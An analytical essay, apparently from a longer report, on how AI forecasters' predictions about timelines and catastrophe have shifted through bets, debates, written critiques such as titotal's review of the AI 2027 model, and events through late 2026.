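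The two men had surprising difficulty finding a question that would resolve soon and on which they clearly disagreed. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and money would be of little use to him then.

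Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school mathematicians. Christiano (2022) recorded their November 2021 forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. Yudkowsky made no forecast on that.

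Early in the conversation, Christiano had given the achievement a lower chance, less than 4% by the end of 2025, as he recalled in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He then looked up past problems and medal cutoffs. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and some years' problems suit a machine, so an AI with several attempts might get lucky. He at least doubled his forecast, which is the clearest change any of these debaters made during an exchange. The argument prompted the change by making him commit to a number, but the reason he gave was what he found in the past problems and cutoffs.

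He also wrote down in advance how he would update his forecasts if an AI won a gold medal. His probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard" (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. If no AI won gold, his 25% would fall only to about 23.7%, because he already thought that outcome likely. He would also take a gold medal as a sign that he was generally overconfident in his forecasts. He would update less if the AI failed on the hardest problems, and not at all for a silver medal.

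Christiano suggested scoring their forecasts in "bits", where one bit stands for a factor of two. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so it would give Yudkowsky one bit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he put the chance of that outcome at 92% and Yudkowsky put it at 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. A commenter thought this was far too large a change for a question that neither man had studied carefully, and Christiano largely agreed.

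In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* could resolve to yes if either of the two men acknowledged the result. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that it had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Neither model solved the hardest problem, so the result did not contradict Christiano's 4% forecast.

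Yudkowsky had the better forecast on the gold medal, but both men had thought it unlikely. Under the squared-error rule that the superforecasting tournaments used, Christiano's 8% gets a penalty of 0.85 and Yudkowsky's 16% gets 0.71. In early 2022 a trader on the market bet its price down from 58% to 40% and thought the bet was a bargain. The market was therefore closer than either debater, though one event is little evidence of anyone's general accuracy.

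The result was even weaker evidence about the speed of takeoff. Christiano had warned that it would mainly test an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and would reveal little about whether AI progress is continuous. The two debaters had failed to find a more relevant question on which they sharply disagreed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest was also a weak test of AI's mathematical ability, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

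Christiano's forecasts have since moved much further than a gold medal alone would have moved them. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this figure in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, along with a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The one in three figure is higher than the 25% he once gave for transformative AI by 2040, even though it concerns a more powerful system and a far shorter period.

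He seems to have changed his mind mostly about timing. His estimate of how likely things are to go badly has hardly changed by comparison. It was 46% in earlier lists, and the four-point rise since then means little because the two figures have different conditions attached.

Other people have bet on the same kind of question. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet that its writer and Michael Vassar arranged on Twitter, with a third person to judge any dispute. The two also discussed by email how winning such bets could lead people to change their views. A bet requires both sides to define the event and gives the loser a reason to admit defeat. But the loser can pay and still think the question was a poor test of the larger dispute, as Christiano had said before anyone knew who would win.

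### Three timelines from 2023

In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, compared their forecasts in a long written dialogue, *AI Timelines*. Each of them had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. They gave medians for when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely:

| | Median in 2023 | Implied date | Position by late 2026 |
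|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 | Shorter than in 2023, by an unknown amount |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 | Median of 2040 for full automation |

Kokotajlo ended up close to where he started. He was the lead author of "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo revised his dates during 2026, but by November he again expected the decisive step in 2027. The 2023 question was about remote jobs in general, while the 2026 forecast is about AI research, so he may have changed his mind about how quickly one would follow the other.

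Cotra later wrote that her timelines had shortened substantially since the dialogue. We cannot measure by how much without another median for the same question.

One reader of the dialogue, who had started with slightly shorter timelines than Cotra, reported moving to the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers, about seven years. The reader thought Kokotajlo's predictions for 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive, but that AI was progressing much faster than in the future Erdil had described as his median. The reader based this judgment on what happened in 2024, though the dialogue had provided specific predictions to check.

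Erdil moved the most. His forecast probably became slightly shorter before he debated his colleague Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* in 2025. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected transformative AI to drive substantial economic growth in 30 to 35 years or more, and Barnett in 10 to 15. They disagreed about whether acting independently over long periods would be much harder for AI than mastering specialized skills. The person who posted the summary had not listened to the four-hour recording, so these numbers may be inaccurate. If they are right, most of Erdil's change came after that debate.

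When Patel hosted Erdil and Kokotajlo on his podcast on November 27, 2026, Erdil was working at Google DeepMind and his median for full automation was 2040. That is 23 years earlier than his 2023 answer implied. If "full automation" includes physical work, his forecast has moved even further, because AI would have to do more than remote jobs.

The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates shrank from 36 years to about 13, almost entirely because Erdil changed his. But the ratio between the times left until their dates grew. Erdil's was 10 times as long as Kokotajlo's in 2023 and about 14 times as long in late 2026, at 14 years against roughly one. Someone planning for the next two years would still get very different advice from each of them.

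In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) identified the main disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo as whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil began by giving this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to make a "software-only singularity" likely. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI so efficiently that progress accelerates enormously without more computing power or real-world data. Kokotajlo argued that AI companies were close to automating their research, and that once they had, AI's current shortcomings, such as its need for huge amounts of data, would fade quickly.

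Patel's written introduction to the episode gives about 20% for Erdil and over 50% for Kokotajlo, so there is no sign that either moved much during the conversation. Kokotajlo did correct Patel, who had introduced him as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo said he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years, but he did think people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slowed down substantially. A listener might think this correction showed that Kokotajlo had become less worried, when he had only added a condition.

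Patel had expected a debate, but his guests agreed on much more than he had anticipated. Both thought even a 20% chance of such an explosion called for a serious plan, and both wanted the United States to stop antagonizing China if a global treaty might be necessary. This agreement was about policy, and it was only partial, because Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how future AIs would treat people and how reassuring it was that current ones mostly seem nice.

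The two forecasts, 20% and 50%, are about 1.4 apart in log odds. Hanson and Yudkowsky were much further apart in 2008, although the two pairs were arguing about different events.

This disagreement will also resolve fairly soon. If no intelligence explosion happens before 2029, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did (80% or more, against less than 50%). If one does happen, Kokotajlo will have given it at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that would count heavily against Kokotajlo's date. Success on Erdil's predictions would not count much against Kokotajlo, since a superintelligence could presumably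 do those things too.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published "AI 2027". Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to improve the economy gradually, as earlier technologies had, because people and organizations are slow to adopt new tools. Kokotajlo's team expected AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automated its own research.

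Members of the two teams then debated each other repeatedly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, lists recorded debates between Kokotajlo and Kapoor, Kokotajlo and Narayanan, and Lifland and Kapoor. It calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, and thought this would overturn the other side's claims about what AI could never do. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw two separate worldviews. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they explained why a middle ground was hard to find and warned that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

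Even so, members of both teams published a joint statement in November 2025. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out what they all accepted. Their points of agreement fall into three groups:

| Kind of claim | What both teams accepted |
|---|---|
| The next few years | AI could still fail at routine real-world tasks in 2029, and its economic impact should at least rival the internet's |
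| The state of the science | Nobody has solved alignment, so safety cannot depend on training alone |
| Policy | Keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require openness and independent audits, help governments track AI, prevent unmonitored self-improvement, and spread AI's benefits through the economy |

Kapoor and his co-authors could agree on all of this without bringing their forecasts closer together, because none of the points requires the two teams to agree on how likely runaway self-improvement is, which is their main disagreement. Someone who expects it in two to ten years can accept that AI may still be unreliable in 2029, because the self-improvement might not have started by then. Someone who thinks it very unlikely can still want governments to watch for it, because watching takes little effort compared with the harm of being wrong.

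The statement is still useful because it rules out some easy misreadings, such as that the "AI 2027" authors think today's systems are already reliable, or that Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is solved. As in FRI's 2022 tournament, people found it easier to agree on precautions than on probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor described their expectations in words like "gradual," which fit many different probabilities, so we can't measure whether the debates changed their forecasts. The other side gave a range of two to ten years, but an author could move from three years to eight and stay within it.

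According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a better test than most debaters offer, because it has a deadline and people can try such an assistant for themselves. But people could easily disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose", since there is no equivalent of an olympiad's medal cutoff.

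In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that his framework remained correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He thought people should take that possibility seriously, but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kokotajlo could accept the claim about the framework, since he expects that discontinuity. Narayanan may have come to think it more likely since the debates began, but we can't tell from this talk, because "seriously" could mean a probability of 2% or 40%.

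## Does detailed written criticism work better than debate?

In 2025 the team behind "AI 2027" and the Forecasting Research Institute both corrected mistakes that outside critics had found in their published work. The "AI 2027" team also changed its forecast dates for advanced AI, partly because of the criticism, whereas few debaters have changed their forecasts in response to an opponent. But the team did not accept the critic's main objection, and neither group gave up a main conclusion.

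### A curve that reaches infinity

"AI 2027" came with a computer model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model extended METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon". An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

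The most detailed criticism of the model came in June 2025 from titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critic, a computational physicist who writes under that name, read the code and objected most to one growth curve, to which the authors gave a weight of about 40 to 45%. On this curve, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

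| Doublings | Months from the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 8.6 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 12.2 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | About 130 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | About 134,000 working years |

The time needed for n doublings is 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never reaches 45, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the time horizon after 45 months would be only 256 hours.

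The starting time horizon does not appear in this formula. titotal pointed out that an AI that could only manage tasks lasting a few nanoseconds would reach an infinite time horizon on the same date. An AI starting at 15 nanoseconds would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes, and then pass every longer task in the last month. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the full model, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

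The other problem was that METR had only 11 data points, which many curves could fit. titotal drew two curves that matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave arrival times for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never.

### What the authors corrected

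titotal also ran the model backwards, which the authors had not done before publishing it. The model assumed that AI tools speed up AI research, so the speedup should shrink towards nothing in earlier years. Instead it fell to about 0.6 in 2022, as if the tools had slowed research down. One of the authors had estimated that they made it 3 to 30% faster.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, traced this to a bug. The model started with research going 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI, rising to 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Eli Lifland, who took responsibility for the bug, had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87, so research would go 1.87 times as fast.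 The bug made research too fast for most of the simulation, and fixing it delayed the median date by nine months.

The authors accepted several other points but rejected the one about the curve:

| Criticism | Response |
|---|---|
| The model implies that AI slowed research in 2022 | Fixed the bug |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Apologized and revised the graph |
| One argument for the curve points the other way | Removed the argument |
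| A section on benchmark scores has no purpose | Dropped it from the next model |
| The model is too complicated for so little data | Kept most of the complexity |
| The curve deserves much less weight | Decided it deserved more |

The argument they removed was that progress was accelerating, since companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But if each model comes out sooner after training than the last, public releases will improve faster than the underlying technology does.

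The critic made mistakes too. titotal had criticized the write-up for leaving out a number, then found it in a table and apologized.

### How much did the dates move?

In their first reply, a June comment, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo said they did not expect the critique to change their overall median significantly. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

The authors paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. According to AI Futures Project, acting on their criticisms, along with a few small fixes of its own, moved the model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. In log odds, that is about 1.05, more than three times the change in the concerned group's median during FRI's 2023 project, although FRI's project measured people's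 judgment about catastrophe rather than a model's output about timing. The bug that titotal found accounts for nine months of the 27-month shift in the median if the effects add up, which they may not.

Changes in the authors' own forecasts are harder to trace to the critique. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a reason for most of them. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 because of "corrections to our timelines model and downlift". "Downlift" apparently refers to evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down, so the critique accounts for only part of the two-year change. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 by August, when he mentioned a good conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and then to 2030, when he thought events were running behind the scenario. He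 did not mention titotal in either case.

The critique may also have had an indirect effect. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a new model that forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. A significant part of that shift came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, and the bug was in this part of the old model. The team acknowledges that titotal's comments influenced its later work, but it had also restructured the whole model, and it did not estimate how much of the shift the critique caused. By AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team's dates had become slightly earlier again.

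We can't tell whether the two sides converged, because titotal declined to offer a competing forecast, arguing that it would also be shaky and encourage overconfidence.

### Why the authors kept the curve

AI Futures Project gave two main reasons for expecting each doubling to be easier than the last. The first is that time horizons are defined by comparing AI with people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If companies can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power, the curve must at some point rise faster than any exponential. The second reason is that long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on specialized knowledge. An AI that learns to manage a one-year project may already have most of the skills it needs for a two-year project.

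They also answered the nanosecond objection by arguing that a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time as well as a shorter time horizon, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI is. If the doublings before 15 minutes were slower in the same proportion, an AI would need about 160 years to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes. This removes the absurd result but does not show that the real curve has this shape.

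titotal had also asked what would cause such sudden gains. Near the end of the curve, AI goes from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. AI's own contribution to research can't explain this, since the model counts it separately, and the supply of chips, data and researchers would hardly change in that time.

Lifland tested the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how hard each doubling would be, without checking what his estimates implied for the model. The curve rose too quickly at short time horizons by this test. He found no other curve that was as simple and fit better, so the new model kept the same type of curve but assumed that each doubling typically takes 8% less effort than the last, instead of 10%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this change would lengthen the wait for an infinite time horizon from 45 months to 56.

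### LEAP's 23%

In one of the first LEAP surveys, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would then choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. In November 2025, FRI mistakenly reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

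A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the question asked for a share of people, not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The two numbers can also differ in LEAP. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%. FRI scored answers by squared error, so 30% is also her best answer. Anyone who read it as her probability of rapid progress would overestimate that probability by half.

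FRI asked about the panel because that makes the forecasts possible to score. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but FRI can count how many panelists choose each description.

The reader could not persuade FRI on their own, and titotal took up the argument. By early December, within about two weeks of the objection, FRI had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The number stayed the same, and people could accept the new wording without changing their views on AI. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and someone who never expects it can agree that the question is about a share of panelists.

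The new wording does not fully correct the result. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, and others probably did the same, so the 23% average may mix two kinds of answer.

The same reader had a more serious objection, which FRI did not accept. Even the "slow" description included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and panelists had no slower option. This may have led them to expect more progress. FRI's researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the "slow" level. FRI was also testing how much wording affected LEAP's results. To settle the dispute, FRI would have to give similar people a version with a slower option and compare the answers.

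### What made the corrections possible

In both cases the critic could point to a line of code or text, and anyone could check it. The exchange was public, so other readers would notice if the group ignored a clear mistake. The group could also revise a document without conceding a whole debate. By contrast, the debates with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", produced a joint statement but no measurable change in anyone's forecast.

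Written criticism also gives people time to look for errors. Few audience members could find a faulty average in a simulation during an evening's debate, and even people who look at the code can miss things. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer had distrusted the disputed curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but had not noticed how strange it was or found several of the other problems. Politeness also seems to matter less in writing than in conversation. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's article but regretted the word "bad" in its title, and said the article sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. The forecasters fixed the bug despite these objections.

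These are only two cases, and both involve the same critic. Both groups were also unusually open to correction, since one offered money for it and the other studies forecasting professionally. Groups that ignore their critics leave less of a record, so successes are easier to find than failures.

Neither criticism was about the probability of catastrophe, and this method would be hard to apply to forecasts of it. Most participants in FRI's 2023 project made their forecasts by rough judgment, so a critic would have had no code to check.

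### Did the groups concede only what cost them little?

Alternatively, groups may accept small corrections because it makes them look open-minded without giving up their main conclusion. Kahneman and Treisman behaved somewhat like this when they accepted unwelcome results and then found reasons to keep their theories.

Some of the "AI 2027" team's responses fit this explanation. In June 2025 they wrote that the critique did not overturn their core conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They could still say this at a probability of 30%. When they apologized for the graph, they added that their real model would have made recent AI results look like stronger evidence for short timelines. They also rejected an objection that mattered to the forecast. Lifland had acknowledged that without the disputed curve, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly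 less likely, though the probability would still be above 10%.

But that explanation doesn't fit the bug. Fixing it moved the model's forecast nine months later, and the authors could have restored the old date by adjusting other settings, many of which they had chosen by judgment. They published the later date, and Lifland moved his own forecast. It seems more likely that they accepted this criticism because they could check it, and kept the curve because nobody could show that it was wrong.

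The LEAP case is consistent with both explanations. The mistake FRI corrected was easy to check. It was also easy to admit, because Ezra Karger thought it had no large effect on the report's findings. The objection about the slow scenario was harder to check, and accepting it would have cast doubt on the answers themselves.

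## Have events moved forecasts more than arguments have?

Events have clearly moved forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, superforecasters came to expect more from AI, and several prominent forecasters moved their predicted arrival dates at least a year earlier, mostly because of what AI systems had done. It is much harder to tell whether events have also moved forecasts of catastrophe, because the latest large survey asked different questions from earlier surveys.

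### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
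| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was close to Paul Christiano's 8% and about half of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 16%.

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect language models improving faster than most people expected, so they should count for little more than one result.

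The experts also expected faster progress on green technology than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

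Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The two groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. These rules did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

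FRI also compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100 and found no significant correlation. So far, neither side has a better record. The experts deserve somewhat more credit on AI alone, but even if they were right that AI would improve quickly, they could be wrong that it will kill people.

A more worried group made more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion,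 but the total was $30.4 billion.

Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that people such as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when AI will transform the economy, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work. A correct forecast of next year's scores does little to settle such disagreements.

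### Nine months of news

LEAP, a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), comes closest to measuring the effect of events alone, because its panelists do not argue with each other. FRI asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists spread their probability over the levels, and FRI calculated each person's average level.

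In summer 2025 and again in April or May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered. The experts' average rose by 0.20, the superforecasters' by 0.39, and the public's by only 0.07. A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level. In 2025, more superforecasters considered "technology of the decade" the most likely level than any other, but by 2026 the most common choice was "technology of the century".

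The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, as one would expect if AI progress had surprised them more. During the XPT, the experts moved more. Months of argument lowered their median forecast of extinction and left the superforecasters slightly less worried. The two studies covered different questions, so they do not show that superforecasters respond to news while experts respond to argument.

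Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive show a similar pattern. In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected it in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey the order reversed, with superforecasters at 2047 and experts at 2050. The definitions of advanced AI differ, and LEAP's experts are a broader group, so the later expert date probably doesn't mean that AI experts have pushed back their forecasts.

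The LEAP dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of both groups thought 80% likely. The median expert's probabilities under that assumption are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of 40% and 60%, so someone with exactly these numbers would reach 50% around 2057.

One of LEAP's forecasts had nearly come true before the survey closed. FRI asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

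### Did expectations of danger move too?

Silver's scale measures importance, so a higher score does not mean more danger. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

LEAP's next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about danger directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

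| Assumption about AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The XPT used the same death toll, and its AI experts gave 12% by 2100, more than LEAP's median expert gives even with rapid progress. But the XPT's figure wasn't conditional on the pace of AI progress, and it came from about 30 volunteers rather than LEAP's broader panel, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2023 collaboration is even harder to compare because it used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. This was also the first LEAP survey to report forecasts of catastrophe, so there is no earlier LEAP figure for comparison.

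The superforecasters in the survey thought AI would probably cause serious harm. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would raise the risk of catastrophe by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. FRI's skeptics had already argued in 2023 that people would react as the danger grew, and this was still disputed after three more years of AI progress.

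### The AI Futures Project in 2026

The "AI 2027" team publishes its reasons along with its dates, so its updates are easier to trace. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace. The team later raised this estimate to about 75%. If progress continued at the 65% rate, AI would take over coding in 2028, and at 75% it would do so in mid-2027.

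In April the team shortened its forecasts for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed this mainly to METR's measurements, which showed AI managing longer tasks sooner than the team had expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of these tasks was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Some of the change came from other people's opinions, since the team gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting early automation.

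People can follow the same measurements and still extrapolate them very differently. At Kokotajlo's doubling time, an AI that can manage three-hour tasks should manage eight-hour tasks in about six months. LEAP's median superforecaster, answering only weeks later, expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030.

Criticism helped change the AI Futures Project's method in its August update, but the forecast stayed almost the same. The project turned to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help, partly because people disagreed so strongly about whether the curve for task length should bend upwards, the main point titotal had attacked in 2025. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The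 extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date in spring 2028, close to his existing median.

The November update was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November 10, he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

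The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

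This conclusion depends heavily on an uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, the same 80% share would mean that AI caused a speedup of only about 1.2 times. The team's methods also gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the team warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors.

### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

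Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

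Patel credited debates on and off his podcast, as well as AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI struggled with high school competition problems. It had since taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. He also cited METR's report and Anthropic's own figures, according to which its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

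None of these events is direct evidence about 2030, so Patel needed an argument to draw conclusions about 2030 from them. He accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI was proving theorems without showing much ability to ask deep questions. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. But AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes a model better, and they can find out by trying it. Patel thought that recent progress in AI had needed little new theory, and that persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas would therefore achieve more in AI research than in mathematics. A skeptic could accept everything he reported about mathematics and still reject this comparison.

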